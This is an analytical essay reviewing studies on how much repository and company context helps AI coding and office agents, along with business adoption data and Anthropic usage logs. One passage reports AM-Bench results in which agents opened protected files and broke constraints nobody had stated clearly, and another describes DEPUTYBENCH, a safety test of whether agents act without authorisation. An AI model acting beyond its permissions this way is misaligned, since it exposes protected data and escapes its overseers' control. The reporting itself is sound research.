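In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (January 2026), Lulla, Zhang and colleagues found that context files save time, which seems to contradict all this. They ran Codex on 124 small changes from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' context file. With the file, the median task time fell by 29%, from 99 seconds to 70, and the median number of tokens the model wrote fell by 17%.

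Lulla and colleagues inspected 50 results by hand to make sure that the agent hadn't simply given up, but they didn't grade whether the code was correct, so a faster agent could still have written worse code. The conflict is therefore only about cost, and it is smaller than it looks, because the median total number of tokens, most of which the model reads rather than writes, was about 1% higher with the file.

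Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of tasks and files. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of 100 lines or fewer and kept only repositories whose context files covered conventions, structure and the project's purpose. Gloaguen and colleagues set no such limit on the tasks they built, and one involved nearly 2,000 edited lines.

Khatri suggests that the two groups tested different families of agent, and that each agent has its own set of borderline tasks on which context could matter. The second point is a useful warning for designing these experiments, but it can't explain this disagreement. Lulla and colleagues never measured success, and when Gloaguen and colleagues also ran Codex, with a closely related model, its average cost rose.

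Khatri's own data suggest a better explanation. The context file for a project called opshin warns that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without that warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt. With the file in its prompt, it did so 2.4 times, and the average attempt took about 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory. Still, a context file could save time if it lists what to skip, or add time if it requires more checks. A study's average would then depend on which kind of file was more common in its sample.

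### Tests that change the route to the code

Early experiments on repository context were closer to tests of whether a model could get the code it needed. A model that completed code in one file couldn't open the others, so other software had to fetch any relevant code from the rest of the project. Tianyang Liu, Canwen Xu and Julian McAuley designed their 2023 benchmark RepoBench for such systems. As Jarmak explains, it scores the fetching, the completion of code when the right pieces are already supplied, and the two together. The separate scores show whether a low combined score came from failing to find the relevant code or failing to use it.

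That distinction is less clear for agents that run their own searches. They can recover from a bad first search, and researchers usually vary how easily the agents can reach the code rather than removing the repository entirely.

*CODESTRUCT*, for example, lets an agent read a particular function or class instead of a whole file. In an ablation on a version of SWE-bench, *CODESTRUCT* (2026) reports that removing this way of reading lowered the success rate by 7.8 points for Qwen3-32B and by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-32B also took in 41% more tokens, because it kept reading entire files and guessed where the relevant part was. The agents could still see every line of the code, but making it more awkward to read hurt performance more than any context file in the experiments above helped it, at least for these fairly weak models.

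Better search doesn't always have such a large effect. Jarmak ran 370 tasks in two versions, on projects that included the Chromium browser, which has 35 million lines of code. In one version the agent used ordinary file tools on a local copy of the code, and in the other it reached the same code through a search server. With the server, the share of tasks for which the search found at least one necessary file rose from 33% to 56%, but the average reward for finished work rose by only 0.035 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.058). Jarmak warns that this interval is probably too narrow because many of the tasks share a project.

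Researchers can also run an ablation in reverse, adding information that only someone who knew the answer could supply. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) describes adding five kinds of perfect information to the agent's prompt, separately and in combination. One example is the list of tests that must still pass after the change. The agent can still explore the repository. This method estimates the most that an ideal assistant could contribute by doing the research in advance.

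*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on specialised projects whose conventions are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 and could read every file, solved 19.1% of the tasks. When the researchers gave it the source code of everything the correct solution depends on, it solved about 23%, an increase of a fifth. Adding the agent's own summaries of what it had learned about that code raised the success rate by only about one more percentage point.

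Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles a programmer preparing a task for a scoped tool, although no real programmer could choose the material so perfectly. It shows that a good selection of code can help even an agent with full access, which presumably wasn't finding all of that code alone. But the right code was far from sufficient, since the agent still failed more than three-quarters of the tasks.

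### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Jiang and colleagues blame most of those failures on unwritten rules. In their main example, the agent had to write a function that sets up a system for answering questions from documents. The project puts each user's question into a standard template before converting it to numbers for searching. The documents have to go through the same template, or the two won't match properly. This requirement doesn't appear in the project's documentation or comments. The agent skipped the template, and its code ran without an error message but returned worse search results. The agent also didn't register its language model in a shared directory where other parts of the program look for it, so those parts would have used a different model without warning.

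The agent never looked for either rule because nothing suggested to it that one existed, which is the same problem as with the tax report in the billing example. But a careful programmer who read how the project handles questions, and asked why, could have worked out what to do with the documents. Some of what Jiang and colleagues call tacit knowledge is therefore in the repository, but it is spread over several places that look relevant only to someone who already knows the rule.

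Their remedy is to make the agent practise. The software picks existing functions from the project, hides their code and has the agent rewrite it. It then compares how the two versions behave, and the agent turns the differences into short lessons. Each lesson stays attached to the code it concerns and appears automatically whenever the agent later works on that code. The researchers kept the functions used for the final evaluation out of the practice set. In relative terms, this approach solved 16.7% more tasks than the best rival method. So written knowledge about a repository can help when, unlike a typical AGENTS.md file, it covers what an agent would otherwise get wrong and appears when the agent needs it.

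An agent can't learn through practice why code was written a certain way if the reason left no trace in the code. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one engineer complains that some knowledge is passed on only by word of mouth. A programmer can ask a colleague why the code looks as it does, but "the model has no way to ask". Others said that loading more of the repository into the prompt didn't fix this and could obscure the relevant information. Some teams now set up their agents to stop and wait when they lack a fact they need, so that a developer can find the person who knows it. This splits one long autonomous job into a series of handoffs, which is how people use narrowly scoped tools.

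The best-known evidence on unwritten knowledge comes from a trial with human programmers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

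On most tasks where they could use AI, the developers used Cursor, a code editor whose AI can search and edit a project's files. The AI therefore had access to the repository but lacked the developers' five years of experience working in it. Becker and colleagues list this lack of implicit context as one of five likely causes of the slowdown, along with the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability, the developers' excessive optimism and their familiarity with the code. AI slowed the developers down more on the tasks they knew best, which fits the idea that they were handing work to a tool with less information than they had.

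But the evidence for implicit context as a separate cause is only what the developers said about it. The trial compared people working with and without AI. It did not compare an AI that had this context with one that didn't. People also work faster in a repository they know well, which would leave less for any assistant to add, however much it knew.

In a follow-up by METR, the research organisation where Becker and colleagues ran the trial, ten of the original developers took part again from August 2025 with newer tools (METR, 2026). This time, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time. For 47 new recruits, the figure was 4%. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR regards the data as only very weak evidence. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without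 AI. METR thinks this probably made AI look less useful than it was.

The ten returning developers presumably knew their projects at least as well as before, and nobody had since written all that knowledge down for the AI. If the improvement is real, the AI's lack of this unwritten knowledge can't have been a fixed barrier. Better tools may have inferred more of it from the code, or may have been good enough at everything else to make up for what they still lacked.

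### What a null result for briefings shows

The context-file experiments support a conclusion only about well-described tasks in repositories that the agent can search. For these tasks, a general written introduction to the repository adds little or nothing to the chance of passing the tests, and it often costs more. A company that wants better code from its agents should probably not start with a machine-written AGENTS.md file.

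These results don't show that the repository itself is worth little. An agent that reads code well doesn't need an introduction to it, so we should expect a null result for briefings if most of the benefit comes from access to the code. We would see the same result if neither access nor briefings mattered, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The losses in the CODESTRUCT ablation suggest that access matters. So do the failures in the Alibaba tasks, where one of the main problems was that agents wrote code but didn't connect it properly to the rest of the system, which is hard to do without seeing that system.

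How much worse a scoped tool would perform is still unclear. To measure this, researchers could ask a programmer who hasn't seen the solution to select the material for each task. One agent would get only that material, and another agent using the same model would get the whole repository. The researchers would have to include the programmer's time in the scoped tool's cost. The result would depend on how many of a company's tasks are self-contained, like the refund function, and how many have a hidden connection, like the one to the tax report.

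The choice of requests would matter just as much. Liu and colleagues sorted their tasks by the share of requirements that the request didn't state directly and the agent had to infer. Across eight models, the average score was 75.0 when that share was less than a quarter and 56.8 when it was more than half. Request length and the number of changed lines were barely related to the score. If context is valuable anywhere, it should be in those underspecified tasks, and an experiment that first rewrites every request into a precise specification leaves most of them out.

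## Testing what company knowledge adds to other professional work

A programmer who wants to know how a company calculates refunds can read the code that calculates them. Most office work has no equivalent. The rule about which customers get a discount might be split between a contract, a spreadsheet and a manager's memory of an exception they agreed to. Company context may therefore be worth more outside software, but it is also harder to supply.

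In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends on knowledge scattered among many people, each of whom knows their own circumstances, and that no central planner could collect it all. His argument gives some support to both context-rich agents and narrow tools. An agent that can gather scattered information from many programs saves people a lot of work. But if people never record much of that information, access to all of a company's records is less useful than it sounds.

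In 1966, the philosopher Michael Polanyi drew attention to *tacit* knowledge, which people can't necessarily put into words and others have to pick up from examples or practice. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing employees' knowledge through their AI agents, uses a later division of tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge, such as the reasons behind a past decision, comes from a person's own work and dealings with others. Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, and collective knowledge belongs to the organisation as a whole. According to *Hivemind*, an AI's memory can begin to capture only the relational kind, from the traces people leave when they work with an AI system.

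Office work also depends on who may decide what. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test set in simulated companies, tests this in a study of 28 tasks. The designers keep the request, the requester and the available tools the same, and change only the record that shows whether the action is authorised. In another version they hide this evidence, so that the authorised and unauthorised cases look identical to the agent. Any agent, however intelligent its model, will then be wrong in one of the two cases, whether it goes ahead or refuses.

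### Technical and organisational difficulty

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a human resources employee who has to find the service dates of a group of workers after a merger. Working out a date is trivial once she knows which rule applies. But the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. These sources may disagree, and some of their information may be confidential. She also has a deadline, so it matters whom she asks first.

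Barres and colleagues call this *organisational difficulty*, which arises when somebody has to find, reconcile or obtain the inputs to a task from other people and activities. *Technical difficulty* is what remains once the worker has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. A job can have a lot of either without the other. For example, a hard engineering problem with a complete specification is technically difficult but organisationally easy.

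A scoped tool handles only the technical difficulty in a task, because someone has dealt with the other difficulties before it starts. In the merger example, the tool does a little arithmetic and the employee still does nearly all the work. In the engineering example, the tool could do almost the whole job. The economic case for context-rich agents therefore depends heavily on which kind of work is more common.

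Benchmark scores provide little evidence of what company knowledge adds to other professional work. Barres and colleagues collected 522 prominent AI benchmarks from industry indices, leading conferences and AI labs' model releases. They had Claude Opus 5.5 check each benchmark's paper for six organisational dimensions: dependence on other tasks, the location of information, authority, timing, conflicting interests, and conditions that change during the work. According to their papers, only 118 benchmarks (23%) included any of these dimensions in the test, and about half of those included just one. Only 81 papers (16%) reported a separate result for at least one dimension. Knowledge held by colleagues appeared in four benchmarks and tacit knowledge in two.

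A high score on a typical benchmark therefore shows that a model can do a job after somebody has assembled the materials, but not whether the model could have assembled them itself. If anything, the score is evidence for scoped tools, since the benchmark gives the model roughly what a careful person would give a scoped tool. People who cite such scores as a sign that agents can replace employees overlook the work of gathering those materials within the organisation.

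Barres and Barton work at Mercor, which makes AI evaluations, so they have a commercial interest in finding a gap in existing ones. They had to support every positive label with a quotation from the benchmark's paper, which offers some protection against bias, but this method can still miss organisational features that a paper doesn't mention. The gap is also shrinking. Of the benchmarks published in 2026, 33% claimed at least one dimension, compared with 1 of the 49 published before 2023.

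### Removing instructions

OpenAI's GDPval uses realistic professional work, but it is one of the benchmarks with no claim to cover any of the six dimensions. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) hired experienced professionals from 44 occupations to write tasks based on work they had done. Each task comes with a detailed request and any files it requires, and other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The benchmark leaves out work that requires extensive tacit knowledge, private personal information, proprietary software or conversations with other people, which is much of the work where company context ought to matter most.

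Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on deliberately vague versions of the requests, which averaged 42% of the original length. These left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on them and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

The researchers removed instructions and pointers to data, but the model never had access to a company, so the experiment did not test company knowledge. The result shows that a good briefing helps, which supports writing good briefings as much as building agents that can do without them. Some of the loss in performance may also come from formatting expectations that nobody could have guessed.

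The paper's cost estimates roughly indicate how much effort a briefing is worth. An average task takes an expert 404 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that an expert reviews the AI's work and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. On that assumption, each percentage point added to the AI's success rate saves about four minutes per task. A fuller briefing that raised the rate by ten points would be worth writing if it took less than 40 minutes.

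In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment of this kind on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's V4 models. They adapted 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or reporting on access logs, by making each task's goal, context or constraints ambiguous or leaving them out. They tested five models in four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs.

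Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. That figure overstates how often the agents did the wrong thing, because some runs counted as incomplete when an agent stopped to ask a question and nobody answered. When the context was unclear, for example because the request no longer specified which sales data was authoritative, the main effect was that agents used an average of 66,600 more tokens per run, probably in part because they had to find and compare possible sources.

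When constraints were unclear, task completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the rules fell by 73 points. The agents broke rules that nobody had stated clearly, such as a ban on opening protected files, but they could do so only because the test gave them tools that reached the protected material. A scoped tool without access to those files couldn't have opened them, even if nobody had told it about the ban. Narrow permissions can therefore replace some context, since a system that can do less needs to be told fewer rules.

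### Using a company's own records

Some judgements in computer security depend on the organisation. *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (Yavin, Zadok and colleagues, 2026) describes two online storage folders that anyone can apparently read. One holds images for a public website, so the security warning about it is a false alarm. The other holds payment records, but the company has formally accepted the risk for a temporary project, and no public route leads to the folder. Because the two folders have identical settings, interpreting each warning requires the company's own knowledge.

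The researchers tested a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent on a real company's systems. The agent could query their current state and search statements extracted from the company's policies, audit reports and architecture documents. It scored 0.83 out of 1 on 32 questions about whether something complied with a particular policy, and 0.86 on 16 questions about whether the systems matched the architecture documents. In 30 other tasks, an old report listed a problem that the live systems no longer had, and the agent pointed out the conflict in 97% of them.

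Yavin and colleagues did not run the agent without the company's documents, so these scores can't show how much the documents added. Such a comparison would have been rather one-sided anyway, since an agent can hardly judge whether a setting complies with section 9.3 of a policy it has never seen. The scores do show that an agent can use this kind of information fairly well when it has it, though even this finding calls for some caution. The researchers work for Sola Security, which develops the system, and AI models did the grading. In every architecture question, the live system matched the document, so the researchers never tested whether the agent would notice a mismatch. The document collection also excluded support tickets and conversations, where many companies keep their exceptions.

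The paper cites earlier comparisons by the same group. In one, their system covered 54.9% of what an investigation should find, compared with 34.0% for Claude Code and 28.1% for Codex. The coding agents could read the same cloud environment, so the comparison is between different systems and ways of organising information and doesn't isolate the value of having the information.

*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) comes much closer to a fair test of scoped tools against context-rich agents. Hua and Lian recreated a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one, with names and details changed. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events at the real company, such as assessing a product's shelf life or auditing a change of supplier. In one condition, the agent could open everything the employee in that job could see, which for some jobs meant 775 files. In the other, it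 got only the files one expert had picked for the task, usually about nine. The model, instructions, computing budget and marking were the same in both conditions.

The agents met 76.7% of the marking criteria with the experts' selections and 68.0% with full access, a difference of 8.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 15.6). They found the necessary evidence less often when they had to look for it themselves, in 72.8% of cases instead of 90.4%. The extra files didn't seem to confuse them, since agents that had read the evidence met 84.2% of the criteria with full access and 82.7% with the selections.

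In the same data, agents with full access met 84% of the criteria whose evidence they had read but only 23% of those whose evidence they hadn't. Some of that gap may exist because the criteria with well-hidden evidence were also harder to meet. Still, task context seems to have mattered a great deal, and about 1% of the available files supplied nearly all of it.

A company might not get selections this good. The experts had over ten years of experience, had written the tasks and had helped to set the marking criteria. Even so, two of their sixteen selections didn't contain enough evidence at first, and one of the experts had to add a file to each. For the same task, the score differed by an average of 6.6 points depending on which expert's selection was used. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the experts' time. They spent about 110 hours on the study at $120 an hour, though this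 included writing the tasks and checking the grading.

In one task, agents had to defend the company's validation of a process. They scored 13 points higher with full access than with the experts' selections, although they found the listed evidence equally often either way. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that the agents needed to make sense of the evidence. The tax report in the billing example is the same kind of record.

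Better searching could also reduce the advantage of hand-picked files. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the three models, lost about 6 points when it had to find its own evidence, while Grok 4.6 lost about 13. If later models lose only one or two points, few companies will want to pay an expert to choose the files.

### When access isn't enough

Some company knowledge is in the records but hard to recognise. *Era by Eon* (2026) tests this in a simulated company, using questions whose answers depend on things like a promise somebody made on a call, or which of several records the company actually relies on. The evidence is always somewhere in the company's systems, but never in the record the question names.

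The best agent gave the right answer in 18 of 24 runs, and four of the six agents were right in 6 or fewer. When a person had stated the relevant rule on a call, every agent found it at least sometimes. Almost none found the right record when the only clues were dates and small marks in the data, and on two questions of that kind the agents gave one correct answer in 72 runs.

The promise on the call closely resembles the sales team's promise to the large customer. A scoped tool with only the billing records could not have found it, but an agent with full access sometimes would. Full access barely helped these agents with the fainter clues, though, and a single sentence from an employee who knew which record to trust might have helped more. As a next step, *Era by Eon* proposes giving agents a written store of such facts. If that worked, a scoped tool could receive the relevant entries too.

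A much larger effect, found in a simulated organisation, is weak evidence of what company knowledge adds. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026) reports that the task completion rate fell by about 50% after the researchers withheld key documents, such as status summaries. But an AI model read those same documents to decide whether each task was complete, so withholding a status summary could make finished work look unfinished.

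### How the effects compare with those for code

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to code and other work, which makes their comparison more useful than one between unrelated studies. They used three existing benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real programming problems; TheAgentCompany, which tests office work in a simulated software company; and MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many different software tools. They deleted one or two details from each request, and classed a deletion as critical if agents in preliminary trials always failed without the information. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded. They also tested agents that could ask a simulated user about the missing details.

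| Work | Full request | Details removed | Details removed, questions allowed | Critical removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 91% | 73% | 79% | 31% |
| Simulated company | 66% | 30% | 37% | 47% |
| Use of software tools | 96% | 44% | 73% | 50% |

The success rate fell by 18 percentage points for code, 36 for the simulated company and 52 for tool use. Part of the difference arises because the code set that Pu and colleagues put together had the smallest share of critical removals. If it had the same share as the simulated company set, code would have lost roughly 26 points, which would remove a little under half of the gap between the two.

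The rest may reflect how much missing detail an agent can recover from its surroundings. A code repository contains tests, similar functions and other clues to what somebody probably wanted, while a folder of spreadsheets may contain far fewer. In cases where agents in the preliminary trials had sometimes succeeded without the details and sometimes failed, removing them barely changed success on code, which stayed at about 90%, but lowered success in the simulated company from 67% to 42%. However, the company results come from only 13 original tasks, and all the models date from late 2025.

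These losses are much bigger than the 2.4-point gain that Gloaguen and colleagues found from developers' context files, but the two experiments tested different kinds of information. Pu and colleagues removed specific details of the request, such as the exact shade of blue for a row of table headings, rather than a general introduction to the project. An agent couldn't find that shade in the company's files, because only the manager knew it. The experiment shows that vague requests lead to worse office work, but not how often an agent could make up for one by reading more.

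WorkWorlds is more comparable to the experiment in which Jiang and colleagues gave a coding agent all the code that the correct solution depended on. In both studies, the agents could already search all or nearly all the relevant material, and expert or perfect selection of that material still helped. The coding agent's success rate rose by about 4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for the pharmaceutical work. The benefit may be larger outside software, but 4 is well within the confidence interval for the pharmaceutical result, and the two studies score success differently.

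The more important difference may be between public and private work. Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, points out that language models learn open-source conventions in training because so much of the training text comes from open-source software, whereas a company's own conventions appear nowhere in that text. On this view, results from open-source projects underestimate the value of context for a company's programmers as well as for its accountants. The argument is persuasive, but the data behind it are thin. At Yahoo, where Bakal works, 67 engineers estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week after the company packaged its institutional knowledge for AI agents, but METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be very wrong.

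In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) studied what keeps chatbots from saving workers more time across the US economy. Apart from built-in limits such as the inability to do physical work, the main obstacles were privacy and proprietary systems. Both limit access to information, which fits the idea that chatbots often lack company context. However, the workers in the study were simulated by an AI model, so the result is a prediction of what workers would say. Privacy is also a problem for sellers of context-rich agents. It may explain why a chatbot can't see a patient's file, but the hospital will have the same concern about an agent that needs access to every patient's file.

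## Reading adoption data for evidence of demand

Experiments can show how context affects the quality of work. To judge whether customers will pay for context, people often use adoption figures, such as how many businesses use AI agents, how heavily they use them and how fast revenue is growing. These figures don't directly measure demand for context, which is, strictly speaking, the extra amount a customer would pay for a system with wide access to their information over an equally capable system without it.

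Usage logs are an AI company's records of what customers sent to its models and what came back. They show real behaviour, including how long the inputs were and what kind of work they involved, but not why the customer chose the product. A firm might buy a context-rich agent because it runs the best model or takes five minutes to install, and then never use most of the access it offers.

Surveys include businesses that don't use AI, which usage logs can't. But respondents have to decide for themselves what counts as "using" AI, and the large surveys record whether a business uses it, not what the AI can read.

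Spending is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer, but a payment to an AI company doesn't show whether the customer bought a chatbot that sees only pasted text or an agent with ten connectors. Where customers pay by the token, wasted context can also raise spending, as it did with the machine-written context files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested. That increase would look like stronger demand in a revenue chart.

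Marketing also makes adoption data harder to interpret. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that technology companies will need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify their planned investments, when they were earning about $50 billion. This gap gives them a strong reason to promote products that use more tokens, whether or not customers would have asked for them.

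### What official statistics show

The best official source for the United States is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. The same survey's figure for August 2025 was 9.7%, so adoption seems to have nearly doubled within a few months.

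Much of that jump probably comes from a change in the survey question. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A restaurant owner who uses a chatbot to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

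Other surveys give very different figures, so people can cite a respectable survey to argue that demand is either strong or weak. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18% of firms that reported using AI at the end of 2025 with the 41% of workers who said they used generative AI for work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that around 70% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but their average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

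The Census Bureau also added more detailed questions about AI between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from about 117,000 businesses, roughly 10% of those asked. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers mainly used generative AI to write or edit (85%), look for information or technical help (50%) and analyse documents (47%), and in 65% of firms they used it for three or fewer tasks.

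A person can do most of these jobs by pasting text into a chatbot, so the answers are consistent with mostly narrow use. They don't establish it, because the survey counts the places where a firm uses AI and doesn't measure how much information each system can access. A firm that uses AI only in marketing may have given its marketing agent every customer record it owns.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms that use AI more broadly tend to perform better commercially. This is not clear evidence of demand for context-rich agents. Broad use may help a firm, but successful firms also have more money and staff to try AI in many departments. A firm could also achieve the same breadth with a dozen narrowly scoped tools.

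Firms' stated plans have become a better guide to their later use of AI. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared businesses' expectations with their AI use six months later. In late 2023, firms overestimated the growth in AI use by a wide margin. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. A survey of how much access firms plan to give their AI systems might therefore be useful.

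### Input and output at Anthropic's business customers

Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index report contains the most direct attempt to find demand for context in usage logs. The analysis covers customers who use the company's API, which lets their own software send requests to Claude and receive answers. These customers pay for each token they send and receive. Anthropic sampled one million transcripts from August 2025 from customers who accounted for about half of its API use. Each transcript is a single request and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session.

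Without people reading the transcripts, Claude matched each one to a task in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. About 44% matched tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs. Office and administrative tasks came second, at roughly 10%.

For each O\*NET task, Anthropic then divided the average length of the inputs by the average across all tasks to get an input index. A task with an index of 1.5 has inputs 50% longer than average. The output index works the same way. Anthropic plotted the two indices against each other on logarithmic scales for about 2,050 tasks and fitted a straight line, which has a slope of 0.38.

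On logarithmic scales, a slope is an *elasticity*, so a 1% longer input goes with a 0.38% longer output. For larger changes, output is proportional to input raised to the power 0.38, so doubling the input goes with about 30% more output (2^0.38 ≈ 1.30). To double its output along the line, a task would need about 6.2 times the input (2^(1/0.38) ≈ 6.2).

Anthropic treats output length as a rough measure of a task's complexity and argues that customers who pay by the token have an incentive to send only the context a task requires. If both assumptions hold, the line relating input length to output length shows that complex work needs a great deal of information. Anthropic concludes that access to information may limit companies' use of AI for complex tasks more than model ability does.

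Its examples make the idea plausible. Claude may need to explore a whole codebase to reorganise one module, but a company usually keeps its code in one place. A sales strategy for an important customer may require knowledge that account executives and marketers have never written down. A company that wants Claude to write the strategy would first have to collect that knowledge from them.

### Problems with Anthropic's reading

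The 6.2 figure deserves little weight because it comes from using the line backwards. Anthropic fitted the line to predict output length from input length, and predicting input from output requires a different line. The two lines differ a lot here because the points are widely scattered. Input length accounts for only 29% of the variation in output length.

We can calculate the slope of the second line from Anthropic's published figures by dividing the share of variation explained by the first slope, which gives 0.294/0.382, or about 0.77. So a task with twice the output of another typically has about 1.7 times the input. Measured this way, input grows more slowly than output, although Anthropic writes that complex tasks require "disproportionately more context".

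The sample also includes only tasks that customers attempted. If a company can't get the account executives' knowledge into a prompt, it probably won't build the sales tool, so there will be no transcript. The tasks that suffer most from a lack of information would then be missing from the data. The data can't show how many tasks customers gave up on, or whether the reason was missing information, an inadequate model or a lack of interest.

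Output length is also not the same as value. A tool that finds the one clause in a 40-page contract that lets the company out of it is very useful, but comparing output length with input length would rate it below a marketing tool that turns one line into 2,000 words of advertising copy. The evidence that output length reflects complexity is thin too. Anthropic showed Claude examples of tasks with short, medium and long outputs and asked for summaries, and Claude associated longer outputs with more complex work.

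Input length is an equally rough measure of context. A narrowly scoped translation tool given a long book has a very long input, but that input contains nothing about the publisher. Anthropic counts all text sent to the model as input, which in the middle of a session normally includes the earlier messages. An agent on its twentieth step may therefore have a long input even if it has read only one file.

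Another finding in the same report also gives some reason to doubt that customers send only what a task needs. After adjusting for the type of task, Anthropic estimated that a 10% fall in a task's cost would increase its use by only around 3%. Customers who respond so little to cost may not bother to trim their prompts.

The same slope could also support the opposite conclusion. If each extra page of input goes with a smaller increase in output, a sensible buyer would stop adding pages fairly early, which favours scoped tools with short, well-chosen inputs. This would fit the pharmaceutical experiment by Hua and Lian, in which about 1% of the available files supplied nearly everything the agents needed.

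But this reading has the same weaknesses. The line compares different tasks, so it doesn't show what happens when a customer adds a page to the prompt for the same task. The most valuable extra page also may not lengthen the output. If the refund tool's prompt had mentioned the tax report, the tool might have written a function of the same length, but the tax return would have been right. The elasticity of 0.38 is therefore compatible with either strong demand for context or very little.

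Anthropic's broader point, that scattered information holds companies back, may still be correct. The experiments on office work are better evidence for it, because they kept the tasks and models the same and changed the information. The large share of coding in the logs also fits it, since code is unusually easy to give to a model. But the logs can't separate that explanation from three others: models code well, programmers can check the results by running the code, and programmers tend to try new software first.

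### Delegating a task without sharing the company

The September report's figures on how people use Claude bear more directly on scoped tools. Anthropic divides use into *automation*, in which people hand Claude a task to complete, and *augmentation*, in which they learn from it, work through a task with it or ask it to check their work. Automation accounted for 77% of the business transcripts and augmentation for 12%, while the split in Claude's chat product was about even.

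Most of that 77% was delegation of whole tasks, although the category also includes cases where people gave Claude feedback along the way. Typically the customer's software supplies some material, Claude does one job with it, and the result goes straight to a user or another program. For example, a company can completely automate the translation of a product description by sending it to Claude and publishing the result without further discussion, and Claude doesn't need to know who the company's largest customer is to translate it.

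These figures support Gwern's view that customers want results rather than advice, but a business can delegate a task completely and still define it narrowly. The logs don't show how often this happens, because a customer's software may have searched many of the company's records before it put together the prompt.

In its January update, Anthropic (2026) found that automation still dominated API use in November 2025. The ten most common tasks accounted for 32% of use, up from 28% in August, and correcting software errors alone accounted for a tenth of all use. Office and administrative work rose by three percentage points to 13%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that businesses are automating routine jobs such as managing email, processing documents and scheduling.

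O\*NET categories describe the work, and a customer can give an AI a lot of access or very little for the same kind of work. This growing concentration therefore doesn't show that customers prefer narrow tools. For example, "modifying software to correct errors" could refer to a scoped tool that repairs one function or an agent that traces a bug through a million lines of code.

The January report also shows the risk of extrapolating a trend towards delegation from two data points. On the chat product, the share of conversations in which people gave Claude a task and let it finish rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% by November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. If so, the shifts in usage were partly due to changes in what the product made easy, rather than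 in what customers wanted.

By June 2026, long agent sessions had become so common that Anthropic changed its methods to account for them. It found that conversations about better-paid work used more tokens, both in its chat product and in Cowork, its agent for office tasks. For instance, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used around 2.5 times as many tokens. If tokens were a proxy for context, this would suggest that more valuable work needs more context.

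But the token count also includes Claude's answers and its internal reasoning. Conversations about the best-paid third of work had 1.53 times as many exchanges as those about the lowest-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each exchange. A long discussion with a well-paid lawyer uses a lot of tokens even if Claude never opens one of the firm's files. There are also large exceptions to the link between pay and token use. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

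The June report also helps to separate the effect of the product from that of the model. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than chat and Cowork. Among sessions that ran on Sonnet models, a gap of 0.26 points remained. People who wanted a blog post typically went through 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but wrote a single prompt in Claude Code. Some Claude Code users may have provided better material at the start, and they may also be people who prefer less discussion. The design of a product and the kind of customer it attracts can change how people use AI, even when the model stays the same.

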